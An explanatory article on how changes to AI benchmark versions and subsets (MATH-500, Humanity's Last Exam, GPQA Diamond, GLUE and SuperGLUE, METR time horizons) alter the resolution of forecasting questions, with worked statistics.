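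A market with "Grand Prize" in its title can fairly follow the prize, since it is about a payment that only the organisers can make. But the organisers also decide what the payment is for. ARC Prize reserves sole discretion over its awards, and it used that discretion in ordinary ways. For example, the published rules offered the 85% bonus to the first eligible solution, but four teams ended up sharing it. Traders therefore have to predict the foundation's decisions as well as AI progress.

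*What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, avoided most of these problems. It asked how well the first-prize winner of the 2025 contest would score, named ARC-AGI-2 as the test and specified which leaderboard column to read. The winner scored 24%, and the crowd had given the 20–30% range a 54% chance.

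## MATH-500 and Humanity's Last Exam: random samples and selected questions

MATH-500 is a random tenth of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 questions selected and corrected by the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. Many testers now use these smaller versions in place of the originals. A score on MATH-500 is normally within two or three points of the score on the full MATH test, and whether it is higher or lower is due to chance. The same can't be assumed of HLE-Diamond scores, because its makers changed the mix of questions on purpose.

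### How MATH was cut to 500 problems

MATH dates from 2021 and has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, each with a final answer that a program can check. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used it to compare two ways of training a reward model, which is a model that rates another model's solutions. One way uses only whether the final answer is right, while the other uses people's judgements of every step. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, gathered about 800,000 of these judgements.

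As the project grew, the people judging the steps began to see several solutions to the same training problem. The researchers worried that the reward model would fit the 7,500 training problems too closely, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training data. They chose the remaining 500 uniformly at random and found that these had a similar mix of subjects and difficulty levels to the full test set.

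Their best system solved 391 of the 500 problems (78.2%). It generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the reward model rated highest.

OpenAI published the list of 500 problems along with its training data, which included the other 4,500. Anyone who trained on that data could no longer use those 4,500 as a fair test. For everyone else, the shorter list cut the cost of testing by 90%. Artificial Analysis includes MATH-500 but not the full test in *AI Model Evaluations*, its list of the tests it has run, and now labels MATH-500 "Legacy".

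### The chance of a lucky sample

A random subset favours neither higher nor lower scores, but chance makes a model's score on it differ somewhat from its score on the full test. The usual size of this difference is the standard error. For a model that solves a share p = 90% of the test and a sample of n = 500 problems, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points.

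This formula is for a sample from an unlimited supply of similar problems. The MATH test has only 5,000, and the sample contains a tenth of them, so the estimate is slightly more precise than the formula implies. Multiplying the standard error by √((5,000 − 500) / (5,000 − 1)), or 0.949, corrects for this and reduces it to 1.27 points.

Suppose a forecasting question has a threshold of 90%, and a model solves 89% of the full test, or 4,450 problems. On the 500, it would solve 445 on average, with a standard error of 6.6 problems. It needs 450 to pass. The chance that a random draw contains at least 450 of the problems it can solve is about 25%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

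| Score on all 5,000 problems | Chance of at least 90% on a random 500 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 8% |
| 89% | 25% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 91% | 82% |
| 92% | 96% |

A model two points from the threshold will therefore usually fall on the same side of it on both versions, but a model one point away has a substantial chance of falling on opposite sides.

OpenAI drew the sample only once, so running a model on MATH-500 again does not average out this error. If the 500 problems happen to be slightly easier than the rest, they will be easier in every run, and probably for most models. The error therefore matters less when comparing two models, since it would tend to raise both scores. Because the effect is probably similar across models, a resolver could also estimate it by running a few models on all 5,000 problems and comparing their scores on the 500 with their scores on the full set.

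If a model scores 90% on a random tenth of the test, its full score is very likely between about 87% and 93%. If nobody knew how the tenth was chosen, the full score could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

### What training on the other 4,500 problems changes

The calculation assumes that the model is as familiar with the 500 problems as with the other 4,500. This is false for any model trained on OpenAI's data, which includes the 4,500. If such a model solves 78% of unseen problems but 98% of the 4,500, because it has learned nearly all their answers, its score on the full test would be 0.1 × 78% + 0.9 × 98% = 96%. The 500 are still a random sample, but they no longer represent the rest of the test. A resolver who insisted on using all 5,000 problems would reward the model for having seen most of them in training.

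The 78.2% score is also hard to compare with earlier scores on the full test, even though the reward model had not trained on the 500 test problems. It had trained on up to 12,000 MATH problems, while the original split provided only 7,500 for training. Training on more problems of the same type can raise a model's score on new ones.

Some of the 500 problems may also have been in the models' training text. Lightman and colleagues note that websites discuss MATH test problems and that the text probably included some of these discussions. They tried to filter the problems out of one part of the training text, but reworded versions are hard to detect. They saw no clear signs of memorisation, and their system also solved 72.9% of 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that were newer than that text.

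In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of the best score on MATH for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, forecasters expected about 13%, but Google's Minerva model reached about 50%. MATH-500 did not exist yet, so the choice between it and the full test couldn't have mattered that year.

The choice of version could have mattered in June 2023, a month after the 78.2% result. Whoever settled that forecast would have had to decide whether to accept a score on 500 problems from a system trained on the other 4,500. The additional training data and the many attempts per problem were better reasons to doubt the score than sampling error, which was less than two points. The forecast for June 2025 was about 52%, and the leading models were well above 90% by then, so the version made no difference.

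### The versions of Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 3,000 questions. Scale Labs' official leaderboard page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 2,700 public questions after review and a private set for detecting models that have learned the public answers.

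In April 2025 the makers reduced the public set of Humanity's Last Exam to 2,500 questions. They removed questions with errors that people had reported for a reward, and questions whose answers were easy to find online. To find the second kind, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search engine, then checked each by hand. They replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve, so they must have removed more than 200. They moved the old scores to a separate leaderboard under the name "HLE-preview".

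| Version | Date | Questions | Difference from the version before it or the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-preview | January 2025 | 2,700 | – |
| HLE | April 2025 | 2,500 | Errors and easily searched questions removed, some replacements added |
| Text-only part of HLE | – | 2,158 | Questions with images left out |
| HLE-Rolling | September 2026 (latest dated version) | – | Continual corrections, some easy questions replaced with harder ones |
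| HLE-Diamond | In use by October 2026 | 1,000 | Corrected questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge |

According to Scale Labs, models' scores were similar before and after the April 2025 reduction. This is partly because the scores were so low. If a 2,700-question exam drops 200 questions that a model had failed, a score of 8% rises only to 8.6%, but a score of 60% rises to 64.8%. A revision that made no practical difference to forecasts in early 2025 could therefore change how a question about today's models resolves.

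The text-only part exists because some models can't process images. Scale Labs at first left these models out of its ranking and listed them in a separate table. As of 1 April 2025, the best score in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) was 18.57%.

### Wrong answers in the exam

The way Humanity's Last Exam collected questions probably let in many with wrong answer keys. A question went to human review only if several leading models answered it incorrectly (or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than guessing). About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. As with the image-recognition tests built from earlier models' errors, this filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model's correct answer to such a question is marked as an error.

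Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers in the key. Nearly all of these 3,500 questions would pass the model screening, since a model would have to make the same mistake as the question's author to be marked right. They would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The reviewers all had graduate degrees in their fields, but a question that the best models can't answer is also hard for a reviewer to check.

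In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong. Wikipedia's article on the exam reports that the exam's own team partly replicated the finding. The estimate does not cover the rest of the exam, which includes mathematics and the humanities.

The official exam kept its 2,500 questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors published in *Nature* in January 2026, still presents that version. The corrections went into a separate copy, HLE-Rolling, which the Center for AI Safety has kept updating with help from outside experts. So forecasters can still look up scores on the original, unlike with OSWorld, whose maintainers replaced the tasks at the same address.

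Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling as a "seamless migration path" for when errors in the original start to limit the best models. The switch may still disrupt a forecasting question, because HLE-Rolling's corrections tend to raise scores and its harder questions tend to lower them. The net effect can go either way and can change with every update. A question about HLE-Rolling should therefore name a dated version, such as that of 17 September 2026.

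### One tester's scores on the original and on Diamond

Artificial Analysis has run Claude Opus 5.5 on both the original exam and HLE-Diamond, without tools such as web search. The model scored 61.4% on the original, the highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* in October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with HLE-Diamond in its overall ranking of models on 27 October, and the same model scored 68% on the new set. A forecasting question with a threshold of 65% would therefore have had opposite answers on the two versions.

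Artificial Analysis describes the original as a test of 2,500 questions on its results page, but explains in its description of methods that it runs only the 2,158 without images. Opus 5.5's score of 61.4% on these is about 1,325 correct answers. Its score on all 2,500 could be anywhere from 53.0% to 66.7%, depending on the 342 questions with images. To reach 60% on the whole exam, it would have to answer 175 of those correctly, or just over half.

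The larger share of image questions in HLE-Diamond (272 of 1,000, compared with about one in seven in the original) is unlikely to explain the higher score. If Opus 5.5 had answered Diamond's 728 text questions at its old rate of 61.4%, it would have got 447 right and needed about 233 of the 272 image questions, or 86%, to reach 68% overall. More likely, it also did better on the text questions, plausibly because of the corrected answers.

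The change has the opposite effect on a model that can't process images. Artificial Analysis gives such a model only the text of the 272 image questions but counts all 1,000 questions in its score. A model that correctly answers 60% of the text questions and none of the image questions would score 60% on the old test and about 44% on Diamond. So the new version can raise one model's score and lower another's even if the text questions are equally hard in both versions.

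The formula that relates a subset score to a full score does not apply to HLE-Diamond, because its makers edited the questions.

### What "full" means in a question about the exam

A question writer might try to avoid these problems by asking for a score on the "full" exam. "Full" clearly excludes the text-only part. On any natural reading, it also excludes HLE-Diamond, although a trader could argue that a score on all 1,000 Diamond questions is a full score on the current edition.

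The word "full" does not settle which version counts. In a forecasting question from February 2025, it would have referred to the preview with 2,700 questions. After April 2025 it most naturally means the final set of 2,500. If the rules give no number, the forecasting question's opening date is the best guide. "Full" also doesn't specify whether a model may search the web, which matters because the exam's makers removed questions that a search engine could answer.

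The resolver must also check that the score covers the required exam questions. On the version of its leaderboard that includes Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, Scale Labs lists a top score of 54.8% on all 2,500 questions. If a forecasting question about the full exam had a 60% threshold, a resolver who used that leaderboard would answer No, while one who used the 61.4% from Artificial Analysis would answer Yes. The 61.4% is a text-only score, but Artificial Analysis's results page gives little warning of this.

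Scale Labs adds a margin of about 1.9 points to its top score, which describes how the model might do on other test questions like these. A forecasting question is normally about the 2,500 questions in the public set. Scale Labs tests all of them, and the model got 1,370 right, or 54.8%, so the margin doesn't make the answer to a forecasting question with a threshold of 54% uncertain. Sampling error matters when a resolver uses a subset to estimate the score on a larger test.

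### GPQA Diamond

GPQA, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, went through a similar selection much earlier. In 2023, its makers released a main version of 448 questions and a subset of 198, called Diamond. For Diamond, they chose questions that specialists in the subject tended to answer correctly and other skilled people tended to get wrong, even with web access. Agreement among specialists suggests that the answer key is right, so the rule favours questions that are both difficult and free of errors. Artificial Analysis's description of them as the "most challenging" questions covers only the difficulty.

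Those two properties affect scores in opposite directions, and for GPT-4 they nearly cancelled out. It scored about 39% on both the main set and Diamond in the makers' own tests. Later models' scores on the two sets may differ. A model that matches the specialists' accuracy in their subjects would probably score higher on Diamond, because it should gain from the cleaner answer key and lose little from the difficulty.

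Few testers still run the main set, so a question that says only "GPQA" will in practice be settled with a Diamond score. Strictly, a Diamond score is not enough to settle it, because a model that scores 95% on the 198 Diamond questions could score anywhere from 42% to 98% on all 448. Diamond scores are also coarse, since each question is worth about half a percentage point. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its ranking on 4 September because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score.

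When a subset is selected by difficulty, its scores can be easy to convert to full-test scores if the makers publish the selection rule. CritPt v2, a physics test with 70 problems, has a hard subset of 40. Artificial Analysis explains that the other 30 are the problems that seven leading models solved in all five of their attempts. If one of those seven models scores 50% on the hard subset, it solves 20 of the 40 problems on average. Adding the other 30 gives 50 out of 70, or 71.4%. A new model of similar strength would probably score close to that, but a weaker one might miss some of the 30.

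## GLUE and SuperGLUE: a replacement after the first test was beaten

GLUE, released in 2018, tests how well AI models understand written English. By early July 2019 the best model scored higher than people did, and GLUE's makers had already prepared a harder test, SuperGLUE. Models did not match the human score on SuperGLUE until 30 December 2020. AI therefore "passed human level" almost eighteen months later on SuperGLUE than on GLUE. The two tests' human scores also came from different procedures.

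### Nine tasks, one average

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tasks. In one, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In another, it judges whether a film review is positive, and in a third, QQP, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Several others test whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. The GLUE score is the equally weighted average of the nine task scores. Where a task has two measures of success, the GLUE website averages those first.

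Equal weighting gives the smallest tasks a lot of influence. QQP has about 391,000 test examples and a task called WNLI has 146, so one answer on WNLI moves the GLUE score about as much as 2,700 answers on QQP.

The human score for GLUE came a year later. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowdworkers and gave them 20 practice examples per task. Five workers then labeled each of up to 500 test examples, and their majority answers scored 87.1. At the time, Google's BERT scored 80.5, and the leading model, a BERT variant nicknamed BigBird, scored 83.9. About six weeks later, the top score was 88.4.

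### Leaving out WNLI

WNLI is based on Winograd schemas, short texts with a pronoun that a reader can only interpret using common sense. In one text, Mark tells Pete lies about himself and Pete puts them in his book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful", and the reader has to work out that "he" is Mark. In WNLI, the pronoun is replaced with a possible name, and the model must decide whether the resulting sentence follows from the original.

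In May 2019 no system on the GLUE leaderboard scored above 65.1% on WNLI, the score a program gets by always giving the most common answer. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, called the task "problematic" and left it out of their average. They reported 82.1 for BERT, while the official score was 80.5. A forecasting question on whether BERT would reach 82 on GLUE would have resolved yes by the developers' results table and no by the leaderboard.

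The effect of dropping one task is easy to calculate. If a model averages A over n tasks and scores W on one of them, its average on the others is

**A + (A − W) / (n − 1).**

For BERT this is 80.5 + (80.5 − 65.1)/8 = 82.4. The published figure is lower, at 82.1, because Devlin and colleagues also counted the two halves of one task separately and used only one of the two measures for three others.

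The same calculation lowers the human score, because people did better on WNLI than on most other tasks. The last column here comes from the individual task scores that Nangia and Bowman published:

| | GLUE score | WNLI | Average without WNLI (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 95.9 | 85.9 |
| BigBird | 83.9 | 65.1 | 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.5 | 65.1 | 82.4 |

Averaged over all nine tasks, BigBird scored 3.2 points below people. Without WNLI it scored 0.3 points above them, but that lead is too small to trust. GLUE's makers had revised another task, QNLI, after finding that models could solve it more easily than intended. The crowdworkers' score came from the old version and BigBird's from the new one. BERT scored 1.6 points higher on the new version than on the old. If BigBird gained as much, its average without WNLI would have been 86.0 with the old version, level with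 people.

Gains on WNLI also contributed a lot to the top score passing the human baseline of 87.1 that summer. New training methods raised the best WNLI result from 65.1% to 90.4% within weeks, enough to add 2.8 points to the GLUE average. If the system that scored 88.4 used those methods, as seems likely, it would have scored about 85.6 without the WNLI gain, below the baseline.

### What SuperGLUE changed

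Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and dropped the other seven. They left the data unchanged for RTE, in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. They put the Winograd task into a new format and renamed it WSC. They also added six tasks from about 30 proposals. In BoolQ, for example, the model reads a passage and answers a yes/no question about it, and in COPA it picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

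SuperGLUE's designers tested proposed tasks on BERT and on people, and rejected any that were too easy for BERT or that people couldn't do without extensive training. A large gap between BERT and people was therefore partly a result of this selection.

| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5 | 69.0 |
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| Gap | 6.6 | 20.8 |

BERT performed about the same on RTE, a task in both tests, scoring 70.1% in GLUE and 71.6% in SuperGLUE. The human score is 93.6% in both because SuperGLUE reused GLUE's figure. BERT did worse on the new tasks, which lowered its average on SuperGLUE. A forecasting question asking whether BERT's average would exceed 75 would have had opposite answers on the two tests.

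### Why "above human level" does not carry over

SuperGLUE was more selective than GLUE about the crowdworkers used to measure human performance. GLUE workers needed 65% on the practice examples to qualify. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critical review of comparisons between humans and models, reports that for tasks where SuperGLUE collected its own human scores, workers had to do at least as well in practice as the median worker. The human score on the Winograd task rose from 95.9% in GLUE to 100% in SuperGLUE. Both tests used about 146 examples drawn from fiction, so the increase is probably due more to the workers and the format than to easier examples.

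The SuperGLUE paper took the human scores for the other four tasks from earlier papers, each of which used its own method. For one of these tasks, MultiRC, people had answered only part of the test set now used to evaluate models.

Where the makers collected new human answers, they generally used samples of about 100 examples. People scored 89% on BoolQ, with a standard error of 3.1 percentage points for a sample of 100. An error of that size on one task would move the human average by 0.4 points. In June 2021 the best model was only 0.6 points above the human baseline, so a small sampling error could account for most of its lead.

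GLUE's human baseline was also low, and Nangia and Bowman called it conservative. On the grammar task, their crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier experiment scored 71.3. Using the linguists' result would raise the human average to about 87.6, still below the 88.4 that models had reached by July 2019. Restricting the test to examples on which all five workers agreed makes a bigger difference, with people scoring 93.7 and BERT 83.5.

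On QQP, BERT beat human workers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures, but the workers had seen 20 examples and BERT had trained on 364,000. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the way the data was labelled, so part of BERT's advantage probably came from learning Quora's conventions.

A model "above human level" on GLUE had a higher average score than lightly trained crowdworkers, and that average included this task. This is weak evidence about how the model would compare with more carefully selected workers on SuperGLUE. A forecasting question about human level should therefore give the human score as a number, or at least specify whose score counts as human level.

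### The forecasting questions

Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) asked whether a model would reach 90% on SuperGLUE. It opened in August 2019, about a month after models had outscored humans on GLUE. The 74 forecasters gave this an 85% chance, perhaps expecting progress on SuperGLUE to be as fast as on GLUE, but the question resolved No.

A year later Matthew Barnett asked for a date instead, in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* (Barnett, 2020). The question resolved to 30 December 2020, about ten weeks earlier than the median forecast. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reports that Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena had passed the baseline by early January.

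Progress on SuperGLUE then nearly stopped. When the Metaculus account MetaculusOutlooks (2020) asked for the best score as of 14 June 2021, forecasters predicted 90.5 and the outcome was 90.4. Sam Bowman, one of the test's makers, told VentureBeat that it was unlikely to detect much further progress and that no successor was coming soon. A forecasting question with a clause switching it to the next version would have had no new version to use.

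These questions named SuperGLUE, whose tasks stayed the same, so resolvers didn't have to choose between versions. They can still have trouble finding a score. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve superhuman few-shot performance on SuperGLUE?* (2020) covers models given only a few examples of each task, rather than trained on thousands. It closed to forecasts at the end of 2021 with a median of June 2023, and it is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2029. If developers stop running SuperGLUE before a model qualifies, the resolver may have no score.

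No forecasting question about GLUE seems to have led to a dispute over versions. GLUE is the first example listed in a Manifold market, *Benchmark Gap #1*, which asks how many years will pass between a model reaching "expert human performance" on all current major language benchmarks and an AI having human-level language skills. However, GLUE's published human baseline comes from non-experts. On the grammar task, a score of 69 would be higher than the crowdworkers' score but lower than the linguists'. A later version of the market's description also instructs traders to assume that the list will grow, although the title refers to "current" benchmarks. Adding SuperGLUE to the list could therefore change the date from which the years are counted.

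### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

After SuperGLUE, many developers turned to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to physics. The human score on MMLU depends even more on who takes the test. Crowdworkers scored 34.5%, while the test's makers estimated that experts would score about 90%. In 2024 a different group released MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions and up to ten answer options instead of four.

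OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, so whether it passes an 80% threshold depends on which test is used. MMLU-Pro has ten answer options instead of four, which makes lucky guesses less likely, but this explains little of the drop. A model that knew 84.9% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 88.7% with four options and 86.4% with ten, a loss of 2.3 points compared with GPT-4o's 16.1. The rest of the drop must come from harder questions and more convincing wrong options.

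### "Or comparable": the Winograd criterion

The best-known forecasting question that depends on a language test of this kind is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), on Metaculus. By late October 2025 it had about 1,700 forecasters and an estimate of October 2027. To count, a single AI system has to meet several criteria, including passing a Turing test, reaching a required score on the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and scoring at least 90% on "a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge". Winogrande is the example given, but a "comparable data set for which human performance is at 90+%" also counts.

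Winogrande has 44,000 pronoun problems, filtered to remove those a model could solve through superficial patterns. LLM Stats' *Winogrande* lists a human score of 94% and a best AI score of 87.5%, by GPT-4, which is below the 90% threshold. But the page ranks 21 models and the leader dates from 2023, so the ranking probably reflects which developers still publish a score. Current models may well pass 90% if tested.

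WNLI also meets the condition about human performance, and AI had reached 90.4% on it by July 2019, six months before the Metaculus question opened. If WNLI counts as "comparable", the question included a criterion that specialised systems had already met, which is probably not what the writer wanted. The word "robust" also counts against WNLI, which has only 146 test examples, whereas Winogrande was designed to be hard to pass using shortcuts.

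People who track the question have sometimes been less strict. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted GPT-3 as meeting the Winograd criterion, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). GPT-3 is older and weaker than GPT-4, so it is unlikely to have reached 90% on Winogrande, and Mollick's count seems to hold only for an easier dataset. He also counted GPT-4.5 as meeting the Turing test criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion. The question requires one system to meet every criterion, so three models that each meet one would not settle it, even if every score were accepted.

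In Mollick's view, only a criterion about a classic Atari game was still unmet, so the choice of Winograd dataset had not yet affected the question's resolution. It could if a system met all the other criteria but nobody had tested it on Winogrande. A resolver would then have to run the test or decide what counts as "comparable".

Two earlier Metaculus questions avoided that choice by referring to an official Winograd competition, and both resolved Ambiguous. They were Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* and Anthony's (2018) *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema*. The second had a median forecast of 88.7. By the time it resolved, the 90.4% on WNLI was available as a substitute, but that score came from a dataset rather than the contest forecasters had been asked about.

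## METR's time horizon: when past scores are recalculated

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks and recalculated the time horizons of models it had already tested. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although it was the same model METR had measured in August 2025. Forecasting questions often ask how fast the time horizon is growing. A revision that affects only older models can still change the answer, because it moves the starting point from which growth is measured.

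### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, an average that gives very slow attempts less weight. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

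METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success on a task of length t as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where METR chooses h and β to match the agent's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A note by METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

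Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks of each length are in the set.

Suppose a model solves 8 of 10 one-hour tasks and 2 of 10 sixteen-hour tasks. The curve passes through 80% at one hour and 20% at sixteen, and crosses 50% at four hours. The testers then add five more sixteen-hour tasks, and the model solves three of them. Its success rate at that length is now 5 out of 15, and the curve crosses 50% at about 6 hours 20 minutes. The model's horizon is 59% longer, though the model has not changed. If its score were the percentage of tasks solved, the same five tasks would have raised it only from 50% to 52%.

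METR's real task set has the same weakness. Its roughly 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and few of them are long. METR (2026) names the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on 29 January 2026, describes an in-place revision that enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It usually removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had an error or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

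METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too weak to affect the trend. These are seven of the models, with 50% horizons in minutes and confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Model | Original version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
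| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Six of the seven new estimates lie within the old intervals; the exception is the later GPT-4. That is reassuring about the measure, but a forecasting question normally depends on the central estimate. For example, a question on whether any model would reach five hours by the end of 2025 would have resolved No, because METR's highest published figure at the deadline was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5. Four weeks later, METR revised that figure to 5 hours 20 minutes.

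METR moved its tests to different software at the same time. The switch had little effect on the new tasks, where o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. Most of the changes in the table therefore come from the tasks or from chance.

The trend became steeper because estimates fell for the oldest models in the table and rose for the newest. The horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but both versions use the original figures for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different trend.

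METR made another revision on 3 March 2026 to correct a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The old method included a penalty term that kept it from finding the values of h and β that best matched the results. The correction changed METR's estimates even though the tasks and the models' answers stayed the same, so a pinning clause that fixed only the set of tasks would not have prevented the change.

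### How AI 2027's authors allowed for the new version

When AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in early 2026, it compared METR's results with a forecast made in April 2025. The forecast started from METR's original figures, but the newest results were on version 1.1. A direct comparison would have counted the effect of the new tasks as progress. The recalculation raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, which is 0.63 of a doubling, or about 104 days of progress at the old rate of 165 days per doubling. For Opus 4.5, the increase equals about 24 days.

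The group therefore adjusted for version 1.1 before calculating the pace of progress. It mentions the adjustment in a footnote but does not explain the method. The choice of method could matter a good deal, because one model's horizon rises by 55% and another's by 11%. The forecast was also about the 80% horizon, which may have shifted by different amounts.

After the adjustment, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central scenario from the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group had originally published, which contained an error. AI progress was therefore either roughly on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which of the two is treated as the forecast.

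The forecasters have since relied less on the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) said it was unclear what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters preferred to track how much AI speeds up programmers' work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That judgement uses METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, so it doesn't correct the earlier grade of 1.04 or 0.66, which measured something else.

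### The doubling-time question

In its survey for 2026, AI Digest asked what the doubling time of METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies the question and lets traders bet on ranges such as 3.5–4 months. Eli Lifland, who also settled the OSWorld question in the previous year's survey, has the final say on the resolution.

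The calculation uses only "frontier" models, meaning those that set a new record for time horizon when they came out. It takes the record-setting models from the 12 months up to the latest such release and fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of their horizons. If xᵢ is a model's release date, yᵢ is the natural logarithm of its horizon, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², and doubling time = ln 2 / slope.

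Under the rules' successor clause, an updated suite from METR determines the outcome if it is a "clear successor" and its tasks are about as hard as old tasks of the same length.

The survey closed on 25 January, four days before Time Horizon 1.1 came out, so participants based their forecasts on the original figures. Version 1.1 probably meets the clause. It kept 155 of the original tasks, some of them edited, and added 73 from HCAST, a collection that had already supplied part of the original suite. The drop for GPT-4 and the rise for GPT-5 suggest that the difficulty of tasks of a given length shifted somewhat, but mostly by less than the margin of error.

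To see how a revision of the earlier models alone can change the answer, take four record-setting models released four months apart:

| Release | Horizon at first | Horizon after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Month 4 | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| Month 8 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Month 12 | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| **Doubling time** | **4.0 months** | **4.6 months** |

The revision raises the first two horizons by 25%, which lowers the slope from 0.173 to 0.151 per month. The winning range on Manifold would change from 4–4.5 months to 4.5–5 months. If all four horizons had risen by 25%, the doubling time would have stayed at 4.0 months, because every logarithm would have increased by the same amount.

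The doubling time can be more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, the analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the trend.

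One trader on Manifold pointed out that the result was very sensitive to the highest value from 2025, and that version 1.1 had raised the late-2025 figures, so the doubling time "will look longer than it is". A doubling time of three months means four doublings in a year. That would require a horizon of 77 hours by late November 2026 starting from the original figure for Opus 4.5, or 85 hours starting from the revised figure. The trader also got 85 hours, after correcting an arithmetic mistake.

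The trader was right that anyone who had started from the original figures should now expect a longer doubling time. But "longer than it is" overstates the problem, because METR also measured the models of early 2026 on version 1.1, so the revised figures compare all the models on the same tasks. Keeping the old value for Opus 4.5 and using new values for its successors would have made progress look too fast.

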